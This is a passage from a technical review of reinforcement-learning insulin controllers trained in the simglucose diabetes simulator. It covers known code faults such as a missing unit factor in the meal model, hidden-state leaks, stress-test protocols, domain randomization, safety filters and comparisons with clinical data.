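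The result matters for dosing mainly because cleaner readings make simulated glucose easier to forecast. A dosing policy also relies on some expectation of future glucose, so it may be overconfident in simulation. But we can't infer from the size of the forecasting gap how much a dosing policy's score would fall. Unlike a wrong forecast, a wrong dose changes the patient's glucose and therefore every later reading. Some forecasting errors would also have little effect on the dose.

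Toye, Gomez and Kleinberg (2024), in *Simulation of Health Time Series with Nonstationarity*, later added changes over time, such as shifts in average glucose, to data from simglucose. This also brought forecasting performance closer to performance on real data, so better sensor models alone would not make the simulator realistic.

### A pump that always delivers

Real pumps deliver insulin in small steps, and rounding can matter for a policy that sends a new dose every five minutes. Child 1's basal insulin is about 0.03 units per five minutes. A pump that works in steps of 0.05 units and rounds each command separately would deliver 0.05 units every time, about two-thirds too much. The excess from one hour would be enough to lower the child's glucose by about 24 mg/dL. A pump that carried the remainder forward would avoid the problem, but training with exact doses gives a policy no incentive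 to account for the difference between these pumps.

Dose limits vary between experiments. Huang and colleagues convert the network's output a, which lies between −1 and 1, into an insulin rate:

rate = 5 · e^(4(a − 1)) units per minute

At the top of the range, the network delivers 25 units of insulin in five minutes, half of Adult 1's daily need. At the bottom, it delivers about 0.1 units per hour, so unlike Fox and colleagues' network, it can never stop insulin completely by itself. Because the range is so wide, safety depends on the method's check for predicted lows. But the predictions start from the same sensor readings that the policy uses, so a reading that is far too high could lead to errors in both the policy and the check.

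The most serious omission is probably the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin from the pump into the body. If it blocks or comes loose, the pump may record doses that never arrive. In the simulator, every recorded unit enters the body and acts, so a policy can gain reward by relying on the dose history, even though a real pump's history is sometimes wrong.

Suppose the infusion set comes loose at 22:00 and the pump records six units over the next four hours while glucose climbs to 300 mg/dL. In simglucose, such a climb after six units would mean a very large meal, and more insulin would be the right response. Extra doses are harmless while the set is loose, but after the person replaces it, the history still lists six units that the body never received. A policy that counts them as delivered will give too little insulin for hours, while one that has learned to keep raising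 the dose may deliver a large amount through the working set.

Even if simglucose included blocked infusion sets, it would understate their danger. Huang and colleagues note that prolonged high glucose can lead to ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can cause coma. None of simglucose's 13 equations tracks those acids, so the simulated patient would have high glucose but could not develop ketoacidosis.

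Patient records could supply realistic pump faults, but researchers may erase these faults while cleaning the data. *Meal and Physical Activity Detection from Free-living Data for Discovering Disturbance Patterns* reports that its records have gaps from pump and sensor disconnections. When basal data are missing for more than two hours, the paper fills in the values from the same time on the previous day. If the pump was off during those hours, the cleaned record shows insulin that the patient did not receive.

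### Few tests of trained controllers

Researchers can't easily settle these questions in patients. Kovatchev, Patek and colleagues (2015) point out in *Assessing Sensor Accuracy for Non-Adjunct Use of Continuous Glucose Monitoring* that a clinical experiment can't adjust the size of the sensor's errors and then observe the outcome. Researchers can do this in a simulator, but no published experiment seems to have tested a reinforcement-learning controller by changing the sensor's error statistics or making the pump fail.

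The existing tests, such as those of Hettiarachchi and colleagues, mostly change the random sequence of errors and keep the same noise model.

*Management insulin dosing for diabetes using a partially observable Markov decision process* examines a dosing method with missing readings by removing 5%, 15% or 25% of the readings from 588 CGM recordings of 38 people after test meals. This can show how missing readings change the recommended insulin dose, but not how that dose would affect the patient, because recorded glucose can't respond to a new dose.

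## Errors in the simglucose code

The UVA/Padova equations leave out exercise and blocked infusion sets. Simglucose, a copy of the UVA/Padova simulator, can also be wrong about things the equations do cover if its code implements them incorrectly. A controller tested in the original simulator would not encounter these errors.

Errors are easy to make when coding the model. *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* writes it with 13 changing quantities, two inputs and 29 parameters per patient. *Large-scale Virtual Clinical Trials of Closed-loop Treatments* (2022) gives food in milligrams, glucose in the blood in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, its concentration in mg/dL, and insulin under the skin in picomoles per kilogram, while users enter meals in grams and insulin in units. If one conversion is missing, the program usually doesn't crash. Glucose still rises after meals and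 falls after insulin, so a policy can train for years of simulated time on a patient that differs from the one intended.

### A missing factor of 1,000

The best-documented case concerns how fast food leaves the stomach. The published formula for the emptying rate is

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min)/2 · { tanh[α(Q − bD)] − tanh[β(Q − dD)] + 2 }

with α = 5 / [2D(1 − b)] and β = 5 / (2Dd). Q is the carbohydrate now in the stomach. D, which the code calls Dbar, is what was there when the meal began plus what the person has eaten since. The function tanh is a smooth switch from −1 to 1, and b and d are fractions that differ between patients. A full stomach empties at close to the fast rate k_max. Once its content drops below the fraction b of D, emptying slows towards k_min, and it speeds up again when less than the fraction d is left.

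Manuel, in *Units in the Meal Absoption Model*, issue 41 on simglucose's issue page, pointed out that the code computed Dbar by adding stomach content in milligrams to food in grams. So a 70-gram meal on an empty stomach gave a Dbar of 70 where it should have been 70,000. Xie, who maintains the program, checked the equation and agreed. (Issue 58 later complained that the program takes meal sizes in grams per minute, but over a one-minute step that is the same number, so the factor of 1,000 stands.)

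With Dbar a thousand times too small, the formula gives the emptying rate for a full stomach until the stomach is almost empty. Both tanh terms equal 1 and cancel, which leaves k = k_max. The next table shows the effect for a 70-gram meal, using round illustrative values of 0.05 per minute for k_max, 0.01 for k_min, 0.8 for b and 0.2 for d.

| Carbohydrate left in the stomach | Correct rate (per minute) | Rate with the fault (per minute) |
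|---|---|---|
| 70 g | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 56 g | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 35 g | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 14 g | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 1 g | 0.050 | 0.050 |

With the fault, the simulated stomach empties five times too fast halfway through the meal. If the first stomach compartment, where solid food is ground up, is left out and the whole 70-gram meal starts in the second, about 67 grams have left the stomach after an hour with the fault and about 40 without it. The fault would have a much smaller effect in a virtual patient whose k_min is close to k_max.

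The error also shrinks when meals overlap, because the code stores leftover food in the correct unit, milligrams. If 10 grams of a snack are still in the stomach at the start of a 70-gram lunch, the faulty Dbar is 10,070 mg instead of 80,000 mg. The slow phase then occurs, but it begins when about 8 grams are left in the stomach instead of 64.

### What the fault does to the best bolus

The same amount of glucose eventually reaches the blood with or without the fault, so the total insulin for the meal should stay about the same, but its timing changes. Adult 1 needs seven units for 70 grams. With the fault, nearly all the food has left the stomach after an hour, so giving all seven units as early as possible works well in the simulator. In the corrected version, about 30 grams are still in the stomach after an hour, and three of the seven units are for that food. Giving all seven units at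 the start would tend to push glucose down first and let it rise later, so part of the dose should be delayed.

A policy without meal announcements would have trouble detecting the difference soon enough, because both versions start near k_max and glucose begins to rise in much the same way. A policy trained with the fault has learned that such a rise continues at full speed, and would dose for that.

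Manuel also tested the repair, using the parameters for a healthy person from the 2007 article on the meal model and assuming a body weight of 78 kg because the article gives none. Manuel then had simglucose output the rate at which glucose enters the blood over three meals. The curve matched the shape of the published one much better with the factor of 1,000 than without it. Its height couldn't be compared because it depends on the assumed weight. The plots were compared only by eye, but the units alone show that the factor is needed.

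### Which results it may have touched

Xie opened the repository on 31 December 2017. Manuel posted the test on 20 March 2022, and on 25 May Xie confirmed the fault and promised a fix. Ecosyste.ms lists the resulting change, number 50, as closed. It isn't clear when the fault entered the code, but it could have been there for more than four years.

Fox and colleagues published in 2020, two years before the fault was repaired, so they probably trained their policies with it. This is an inference from the dates, not a finding from the code. Their copy of the simulator, in MLD3's *Public code release for Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, would lack the fault only if they had fixed it themselves or if it entered simglucose later. Pan and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues used the same environment and may have inherited the fault.

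If so, two of Fox and colleagues' results should be rechecked. Their policy gives more than half of the day's insulin in the hour after meals, which is what fast absorption would reward. Fast absorption also causes the most trouble for controllers that react slowly, so the fault may have widened the policy's lead over PID. Both explanations are guesses, and nobody seems to have rerun the published policies in the corrected version.

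Running the old policies and the basal-bolus rule in both versions of the code, then retraining the policies in the corrected one, would show whether they relied on the fault. The experiment would be worth doing and take little work. The two versions differ by only one multiplication, so no other change to the code could explain a difference in results.

### Other reported faults

Ecosyste.ms also lists several complaints, described here mainly from their titles. Each title is one user's claim, and a status of "closed" can mean that the maintainer fixed a bug or that the user was mistaken. The statuses below are from late 2024.

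| Issue | Complaint | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Tissue glucose computed from the mass of glucose in the blood, not its concentration | closed |
| 38, 63 | Errors in the risk index | open |
| 58 | Meal size in grams per minute where the code expects grams | closed |
| 61 | Error in the risk index in the program's reports | closed |
| 71 | Wrong insulin unit and a problem with meal settings | open |
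| 78 | Reported carbohydrate and insulin depend on the sensor's sampling time | open |

Issue 20 may be harmless. Glucose concentration is mass divided by a constant volume, which is a little under 2 dL per kilogram in the published model. The delay between blood and tissue is linear, so dividing after the delay gives the same reading as dividing before it. If the code never divided, readings would be almost twice as high as they should be, and users would have noticed. In the report copied by Lightrun, a user got a reading of 126.6 mg/dL on every reset of Adult 1, and that looks like a normal concentration.

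The insulin complaint is more worrying, because training can completely hide a unit error. If the simulator delivered only half of every dose, a learned policy would double its doses and score as well as before, but on a real pump it would overdose its user at every meal. A fixed clinical rule can't adapt like this, so it would do badly in the simulator and reveal the error. Strange performance by a basal-bolus rule on a virtual patient is therefore a reason to check the units before concluding that the learned policy is better. It is unclear from the title of issue 71 whether it describes an error of this kind or a user who entered units per hour where the program takes units per minute.

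Issue 78 matters for policies that read their own dose history. If the program reports insulin as an average per minute, a single dose of one unit appears as 0.33 with a three-minute sensor and 0.2 with a five-minute one. Someone who swaps the sensor between training and testing would unintentionally change the policy's inputs, and might blame any resulting drop in performance on sensor noise.

Simglucose's default reward is the drop in the risk index, so errors in the index are also errors in the reward. Correcting them changes what the policy is trained to maximize but doesn't change the virtual patient. On 20 August 2023, Xie announced that the index computation had been fixed and described the problem as an incompatibility with a numerical library, but issues 38 and 63 stayed open. Fox and colleagues trained on the Magni risk, so these errors shouldn't have affected their policies.

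Some of the reports come from the simulator's maintainer, Xie, which makes them stronger. According to the titles of two changes he made in 2024, the random starting glucose did not work, so some policies may have trained on less varied starting glucose than their designers believed.

### The hidden state

Since 10 September 2018, simglucose has passed every controller the patient's full state, as *patient_state*, along with the sensor reading. This state consists of the patient model's 13 variables, most of which no device can measure in a person.

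The extra channel that carries the state is useful for debugging and isn't a bug. Standard reinforcement-learning programs ignore it and pass the policy only the observation. But a researcher who writes a custom controller can feed the state to the network with one line of code, on purpose or by accident.

Fox and colleagues deliberately gave an "oracle" policy the patient's true state instead of the four-hour history of readings and doses. They wanted to measure how much a policy loses by having to infer that state.

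| | Ordinary policy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk | 6.50 | 3.58 |
| Time in range | 72.7% | 78.8% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 26.2% | 21.2% |
| Catastrophic failures | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The oracle's risk is 2.92 points lower than the ordinary policy's, which is 2.36 points lower than PID's. A study that leaked the state to its policy by mistake could therefore report a larger improvement than Fox and colleagues achieved without a leak.

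Some of the oracle's 2.92-point advantage may come from its network rather than its extra information. The oracle uses a plain network with two layers of 256 units, while the ordinary policy uses a recurrent network, built to process sequences, which may be harder to train. But most of the advantage probably comes from information about meals. The oracle's input shows a meal in the stomach before glucose changes, which is nearly as good as an announcement. The policy that gets automatic meal boluses, and no other hidden information, reaches 4.24.

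A policy that needs all 13 numbers can't run on a patient, so that leak would be discovered before it hurt anyone. Partial leaks are more likely to go unnoticed. A designer might replace the exact amount of food in the gut with an estimate from the user's carbohydrate count, then find that the policy had learned to rely on a number that was never wrong in training. A simple check is to fill the state channel with random numbers during testing. If the score changes, the controller was using that channel.

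### Knowing which simglucose was used

The simglucose code has changed over time, so results attributed to "simglucose" can come from different simulators. Citations rarely identify the version used. Xie still asks users to cite version 0.2.1, from 2018, although the package has had 22 versions, and papers such as *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) do so. Even the correct version number may not identify the code. According to issue 23, the installable package dated from September 2018, while newer code carried the same number. Xie also warns in the instructions that the two ways of installing the program may give slightly different code.

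*Fully-Automated Patient-Agnostic Diabetes Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Milton and Lieck, 2025) contains a comparison that this may distort. Milton and Lieck report 80.3% time in range for their policy on an improved version of the simulator with standardized meals, against 72.7% for Fox and colleagues' policy. Fox and colleagues published the same 72.7% in 2020, so it may come from their paper and not from a new run. Milton and Lieck's PID controller also scored 5.6 points higher than Fox and colleagues' (77.3% against 71.7%), so much of their policy's 7.6-point lead may come from easier conditions or better tuning. The comparison within Milton and Lieck's own simulator is more reliable. There, their policy beats PID by 3.0 points, which is a respectable margin because the policy controls patients it never trained on.

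Researchers can fix this by recording the exact commit (the saved state of the code that ran) or by publishing the simulator with the policy. Hettiarachchi and colleagues name version 0.2.2 and include its source in their repository. The code in uithub's *offline glucose* installs a personal copy of simglucose without naming a commit, so anyone who installs it later may get different code. The parameter file should be recorded or published too. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas* takes all 13 starting values from it and randomizes only the three for glucose, so an edit to the file would change the experiment.

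### Tests that would catch such errors

A unit test, which automatically checks one small piece of code, would have caught the stomach fault if it had simulated eating 70 grams of carbohydrate on an empty stomach and checked that emptying is slow when half is left. Checking that all the carbohydrate eventually leaves the stomach would not have caught it, because that happens with or without the fault.

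Another protection is software that tracks units. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, has built the 2007 meal model in a package where quantities have declared units. If one number is declared in milligrams and another in grams, the software can convert them or block the addition.

Other implementations can also serve as references. BioSimulations' *Meal simulation model of the glucose-insulin system* is a runnable copy of the 2007 model. It describes people without type 1 diabetes, so its glucose levels don't apply, but the meal part is the same, and a script could repeat Manuel's comparison after every change to the code. Separate simulators are also available, such as Ecosyste.ms' *Differentiable simulators for Type 1 Diabetes research in Jax and PyTorch*. Agreement between two programs is weak evidence that either is correct if one programmer copied from the other. The best check would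 be to run simglucose and the original simulator with identical patients, meals and doses and compare the results minute by minute, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Good scores are a poor substitute for these checks. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* compares a JavaScript and a Swift version of the same dosing algorithm. The JavaScript original contained bugs and still achieved high time in range in simglucose, which the paper credits to the algorithm's robustness. That may be right, but anyone who had looked only at time in range would have missed the bugs.

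## Stress tests and training changes inside simulation

Running an old policy in a corrected copy of simglucose would show whether the policy relied on the stomach fault. The same method works for any suspected artifact that researchers can switch on and off in code. It requires few resources and puts nobody at risk. But it only compares one simulator with another, so it can't show which is closer to a real patient.

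### Changing one thing at a time

Take the 2013 revision, which makes insulin act more strongly at low glucose and which simglucose lacks. A researcher who wants to know whether a trained policy doses too aggressively because of this gap could proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the policy so that it can't adapt during the test.
2. Copy the simulator and change only the uptake equation in the copy.
3. Keep the reward, meals, sensor, pump and rule for ending a run the same, and use the same random seeds in both versions.
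4. Run the frozen policy in both versions.
5. Run a simple controller, such as the basal-bolus rule, in both versions.
6. Train new policies in the changed version with the same algorithm and amount of data, and run them in both versions too.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment, so the risk scores below are invented. Lower is better.

| Controller | Original simulator | Changed simulator |
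|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Basal-bolus rule | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Policy retrained in the changed simulator | 7.5 | 7.0 |

The frozen policy's risk rises by 4 points and the rule's by 1. If the rule's 1-point rise reflects how much harder the change makes the task, the policy's other 3 points come from something specific to the policy. The same algorithm can control glucose well with the change in place, since the retrained policy scores 7.0. If it had also scored 10.5, the more likely explanation would be that a policy of this kind doesn't get enough information to cope with the change.

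In the original simulator, the frozen policy scores 1 point higher than the retrained one. If that lead is real, the frozen policy is exploiting the simulator by dosing in a way that raises its score only without the revision. Random variation between training runs could also produce a 1-point lead, so researchers should train several policies in each version of the simulator and compare the averages.

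Testers should also make a change of similar size to a part of the simulator that nobody suspects is being exploited. A policy that loses just as much performance from that change is brittle in general. Comparing the policy with more than one simple controller would help, because a controller that keeps glucose high would hardly be affected by a change that matters only at low glucose. They should count simulated deaths separately, since a run that ends on the second day adds only two days to the average risk.

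What counts as one change isn't always obvious. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the differences between simulation and reality into gaps in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. For insulin controllers, these correspond to the sensor, the pump, the patient's body and meals, and the risk score. Swapping sensor brands in simglucose can change both the noise and the time between readings, which would be two changes.

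Outside medicine, *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) tests agents on physical systems, comparing those frozen after training in simulation with those retrained on the physical systems. On a scale where a human player scores 1, the frozen agent scored below 0.03 on systems with real-world inputs. Because the physical systems differ from the simulation in many ways, the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the low score.

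### Why a large loss doesn't prove the simulator wrong

If a researcher made simulated insulin act twice as slowly, a policy trained on the normal delay would probably give a second dose before the first had taken effect, and its score would fall sharply. A simple controller might lose less, and a retrained policy would recover most of the loss. These results would look like the ones in the table, but learning the normal delay does not exploit a gap in the simulator, because real insulin has a delay too.

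The protocol therefore shows that a policy depends on a feature, but other evidence has to show whether the feature is false. That evidence came from lowering people's glucose in a clinic for the 2013 revision, and from laboratory blood measurements for sensor calibration. Whether regular mealtimes are a false feature depends on who will use the controller.

A small loss means only that this policy doesn't rely on the feature. The feature may still be false, and the next policy trained in the same simulator may learn to use it.

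### Moving the policy to another simulator

Researchers can also test a frozen policy in a simulator with different equations. The Oregon simulator is a natural choice because it includes exercise and uses the Hovorka model, a separate description of glucose and insulin. Another is Dosing-RL Gym, which *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes as an expanded version of the smaller Bergman model. *DiabAgent* (2026) introduces a third, DiabetSim, which adds activity, illness and day-to-day variation.

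The virtual patients in the two simulators must have similar daily insulin needs, and the policy must receive its readings and doses in the same units and at the same intervals. Otherwise the test may only detect a conversion error. The test should also run the basal-bolus rule in the second simulator, with its ratios recalculated from each new patient's daily insulin.

I found no published test of this kind for a reinforcement-learning policy. In the closest one, Scharbarg and colleagues moved a conventional control law to the Oregon simulator and ran it on 99 virtual patients for two days, with several meals and one period of exercise. They couldn't easily convert the Hovorka parameters into those of their own model, so they first fitted their model to the test scenario. That is reasonable for a controller that needs a model of each patient, but it gave the control law information about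 the test conditions that a frozen policy wouldn't have.

If a learned policy failed such a test, it would be hard to say why, because dozens of equations and parameters change together. Success would be more informative, because it would suggest that the policy doesn't depend heavily on anything that differs between the two simulators. Both could still share an error, though. For example, Simglucose and the Oregon simulator both leave out stress.

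A second simulator has its own errors, such as the Oregon liver equation, which looks wrong as printed. A policy could fail there because it had correctly learned something that simulator gets wrong.

### New patients with the same equations

The largest recent stress test, *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, changes the simulated patients while keeping the same equations. Kwon, Lamp and Feng tested eight algorithms designed to maximize reward while keeping a measure of danger below a limit. Their simulator adds exercise and daily rhythms to the UVA/Padova equations and covers both type 1 diabetes and type 2, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it. The policies recommend boluses and meals to a simulated patient who doesn't always comply, while basal insulin stays fixed.

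For each type of diabetes and each age group, every algorithm trained on one virtual patient and then dosed insulin for nine others without further training. Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on the new patients. CPO (constrained policy optimization), one of the stronger algorithms, fell from 87.3% to 76.7%, and its risk index rose from 4.1 to 5.7. It therefore met both intended limits, a risk index below 5 and time in range above 80%, on its training patients but neither on the new ones. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, gained 2 points, but only because it started so low, at 37%.

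The result is a good warning against assuming that a policy will stay within safety limits because it did so in training. The size of the loss is harder to interpret, because training on several patients would probably have reduced it. Kwon and colleagues argue that training on one patient stops the policy from memorizing many patients' parameters and forces it to learn general dynamics, but a policy that sees only one patient gets no training signal about how patients differ.

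These policies failed to generalize, but the test can't detect simulator exploitation because the training and test patients share every equation. If an equation is wrong, it is wrong for all ten patients in a group, so a policy that exploits the error can do so with each of them. The test could show a loss of zero even if that policy were dangerous for real people.

### Failures that appear once in twelve years

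Severe failures may be too rare to show up in an ordinary test. Fox and colleagues took policies from other patients, fine-tuned them for each new patient and tested them in 9,000 ten-day runs. Glucose fell below 5 mg/dL in 20 of those runs. The first five test seeds covered more than 12 years of simulated data and included no such failures.

That clean result wouldn't even have been unusual. Five seeds, 30 patients and three policies per patient give 450 runs, in which one failure is expected at a rate of 20 in 9,000. The chance of seeing none is

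e^(−1) ≈ 37%

If n independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 450 runs, that is 0.67%, three times the rate Fox and colleagues eventually found. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 82 simulated years. A one-change test needs that many runs for each version of the simulator.

Many studies test far less. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) ran each personalized policy for 90 days in the simulator it had trained on. At the rate in Fox and colleagues' test, one failure per 4,500 days, a 90-day run would have about a 2% chance of revealing a failure.

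Fox and colleagues also found only five failures when runs lasted three days instead of ten, and they suggest that longer runs fail more often. This is true mostly because longer runs contain more days. At a constant daily failure rate, three-day runs would produce six failures for every 20 in ten-day runs, so the data provide little evidence that the daily risk rises as a run continues.

The same arithmetic applies to a more encouraging result. When Fox and colleagues kept only the best of three policies for each patient, the failure rate of the policies trained from scratch fell from 0.07% to zero. At the old rate, the remaining 3,000 runs would be expected to include two failures, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in seven, so the improvement may be luck. All of these calculations assume independent runs. If failures cluster in a few patients, such as Adult 9, the real uncertainty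 is larger.

Policies can also develop new failures while their average score improves. Before fine-tuning, the policies taken from other patients had no catastrophic failures. The catastrophic failure rate was 0.5% after five rounds of training on the new patient and 0.22% at the end, even though median risk improved over the full training. Fox and colleagues suggest that training on one patient may teach overly aggressive treatment. That would fit a policy exploiting details of its simulated patient, but ordinary training instability could produce the same pattern.

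### Randomizing the simulator during training

Domain randomization is meant to prevent the dependence on exact simulator values that stress tests find after training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes the method in robotics as varying parameters such as friction, mass and sensor noise during training. For insulin, a program could draw a new insulin sensitivity, stomach-emptying rate and sensor lag for every run, so that a policy can't base its doses on one exact value of each.

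This protection costs performance. Suppose Adult 1's glucose is 250 mg/dL and the target is 110. With a known sensitivity of 35.7 mg/dL per unit, the correction is 3.9 units. If sensitivity might be 50% higher, the largest dose that keeps glucose at or above 70 is

(250 − 70) / (1.5 × 35.7) ≈ 3.4 units

and on an ordinary day that dose leaves glucose at 130. If sensitivity might be double, the dose drops to 2.5 units and glucose ends at 160. A policy that can infer today's sensitivity from recent readings would lose less, but four hours of history may not be enough for that.

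*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same trade-off in robots. Randomization helps when the real system lies within or near the training range, but too wide a range makes a policy cautious even under normal conditions. Unrealistic combinations of parameters can also teach the policy the wrong behavior. It recommends measuring the important parameters as accurately as practical, randomizing those that remain uncertain, and testing under both normal and unfamiliar settings.

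Researchers still have to choose the range of parameter values used in training. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a policy on values between 1.5 and 2.5 for a laser parameter that experts had estimated at about 2. The paper calls this choice brittle because limits that are too narrow leave the policy unprepared, and limits that are too wide reduce its performance. For insulin, a range based on 30 virtual patients would carry over any errors in those patient models.

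### Why random parameters can't replace a missing equation

*Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control* (2025) suggests, more optimistically, that randomizing parameters can also compensate for wrong or oversimplified assumptions. This works if some setting of the parameters produces the missing effect. For instance, raising V_mx for a few hours imitates part of what exercise does. But the change has to happen during the simulation. If the program draws V_mx only once, at the start, each simulated patient's insulin sensitivity stays the same even after exercise.

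Other effects lie beyond any setting. One is the stronger insulin effect at low glucose, which the 2008 uptake equation lacks. In that equation, halve tissue glucose from g to g/2 while insulin's action stays the same, and uptake changes by the factor

(K_m0 + g) / (2·K_m0 + g)

which is below 1 for every positive K_m0. V_m0 and V_mx cancel out. So every patient that randomization could create takes up less glucose when glucose is low. The extra term in the 2013 equation can push the factor above 1. A policy could train on a million random versions of the 2008 equation without ever meeting such a patient.

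Mathematical safety guarantees can have the same limit. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) presents a controller that is provably safe when a patient's parameters are uncertain. The guarantee covers incorrect parameter values, but not effects the model leaves out. To test mismatch, the paper sets up the controller with one virtual patient's parameters and runs it on another patient.

Many existing methods in the wider field also address only particular sources of mismatch, according to *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of 17 algorithms meant to withstand differences between training and use. Someone has to suspect that exercise or a blocked infusion set could cause a mismatch before a program can include it.

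### Searching for the worst case

Randomly drawn scenarios rarely include the most dangerous combination of events. In adversarial training, a second program, the adversary, searches for the disturbances that hurt the controller most, and the controller then trains on them. The adversary might cancel lunch just after a large early dose, or add a sensor error that makes falling glucose look steady. Training on such cases should remove weaknesses that would not show up in years of ordinary simulated days.

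The adversary needs limits, because without them it can always defeat the policy with absurd events, such as ten skipped meals in a row. A policy trained against such events would give too little insulin on normal days. The search also can't find failures that the simulator can't produce, so it can find the worst meal schedule in simglucose but not ketoacidosis. Kwon and colleagues write that research on randomization and adversarial training has mostly measured reward, so less is known about whether safety limits hold.

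### Filters that predict glucose

A safety filter checks the policy's doses during use without changing the policy. Kwon and colleagues' filter takes the policy's most likely boluses, predicts glucose after each, and lowers the probability of any bolus that would take glucose below 80 mg/dL or too high, without ruling it out. When glucose is between 60 and 80, the prediction check is off because small errors made it overreact. Below 60, a fixed rule stops insulin and gives carbohydrate.

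The abstract reports gains of 13 to 14% in time in range for strong algorithms, but those figures are for type 2 diabetes with a pump. The table gives the gains in percentage points. PPO-Lag is also one of the stronger algorithms.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4.7 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 8.1 | 14.2 | 4.5 |
| Average of all eight | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

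In the paper's text, the average gain for type 1 diabetes is 6.08 points. Its results average 4.5 points over all eight algorithms, and about 6.1 without the two that the filter didn't help. The gain is still worthwhile, though some of it may come from the carbohydrate rule rather than the predictions.

A simpler filter with fixed glucose and insulin limits often made control worse in the same study. Large corrections caused low glucose, which triggered meals, and glucose began to swing. This resembles the cycle of sugar and insulin that simglucose can't produce.

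The predictive filter learned to forecast glucose in the same simulator where it was tested, and its typical error was 4.4 mg/dL over two hours. It acts at 80 mg/dL to keep glucose above 70, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL. If errors are normally distributed, a forecast will be too high by more than that only about 1% of the time. Real glucose is much harder to predict. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) tested forecasters on records from four clinical trials, and the best had typical errors of 22 to 31 mg/dL after just one hour. With a typical error of 22 mg/dL, the filter's margin would be too small about a third of the time.

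Low average error doesn't make a forecaster safe for choosing doses either. Namazi and Shakeri ran pairs of episodes in the UVA/Padova simulator with the same history and meals but different insulin. When basal insulin changed, several forecasters got the direction of the effect wrong in more than 90% of cases. A controller gives more insulin when glucose is rising, so a forecaster trained on the controller's records can learn to predict that insulin raises glucose. A filter that uses such a forecaster would approve extra insulin for a patient heading for a low.

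The evidence for other filters is more limited. Huang and colleagues report that their filter raised time in range without increasing severe highs or lows, but this doesn't show that it prevents them. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) tested a filter on three virtual adults for 14 days each, with the same four meals every day. Adult 1 still spent 9.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL. The filter skips its forecast check when glucose is high and rising, which is when the controller is most likely to choose large doses.

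The simple controller in that study is also suspiciously bad. Its fixed meal-bolus rule kept Adult 2's glucose in range only 1.6% of the time, while a similar rule reached a median of 71% in a study by Fox and colleagues. Liu and colleagues may have used poor settings or the wrong insulin units, and either mistake would make their method's lead over the rule meaningless.

A filter can correct a policy's dependence on an artifact, but it can also hide it. If both were trained on simglucose, both may be fitted to its mild lows, and the filter will then pass doses that would be dangerous under the 2013 equation. Researchers should run the one-change protocol with the filter on and off, and count how often it intervenes. If the policy causes more lows after the change but the filter intervenes no more often, the filter probably depends on the same artifact.

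## Comparing the simulator with clinical data

To check whether a feature of the simulator also occurs in people, researchers need human measurements. Clinical trials are the obvious source because staff record each participant's meals, insulin and glucose. Researchers can give virtual patients the same food and insulin, then compare the glucose curves. The UVA/Padova model does fairly well in these comparisons, but the comparisons only test insulin doses that participants received.

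### What counts as a match

A simulator can match patients in several ways. It may reproduce a group's averages, such as time in range, or include a virtual patient with a similar glucose trace for each one recorded. A harder test is to fit the model to one day of a person's data and predict the next day's glucose. The hardest is to predict what the person's glucose would have been on the first day with different insulin doses.

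A reinforcement-learning policy learns by comparing doses, so the simulator needs to pass this last test. The published validations mostly test group averages and whether the simulator has a virtual patient similar to a real one.

### The 2013 version against 24 patients

Visentin and colleagues published the main comparison for the 2013 version of the simulator in 2014, and Visentin's 2016 doctoral thesis, *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, gives the details. The data came from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier. Each stayed in hospital twice for 22 hours, once on their usual insulin treatment and once with a control algorithm managing their insulin. During each stay, they ate a dinner with about 71 grams of carbohydrate and a breakfast with about 53. Staff drew blood every half hour after meals, or every 15 minutes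 around an episode of low blood glucose. This produced 96 post-meal glucose traces.

The researchers gave the meal and insulin from each trace to all 100 virtual adults and scored how closely each one followed the measured glucose:

fit = 1 − √[ Σ(measured − simulated)² / Σ(measured − mean)² ]

A perfect match scores 1, and a flat line at the person's average scores 0. For each trace, the researchers kept only the virtual adult with the highest score. They then judged the match with an error grid, a method from sensor testing that grades errors by how dangerous it would be to act on them.

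| Measure | Patients | 2013 version | 2008 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable readings below 70 mg/dL | | 86.4% | 40.7% |
| Acceptable readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL | | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Acceptable readings above 180 mg/dL | | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 157.3 | 155.9 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 33.9% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Episodes of hypoglycemia | 37 | 32 | 19 |

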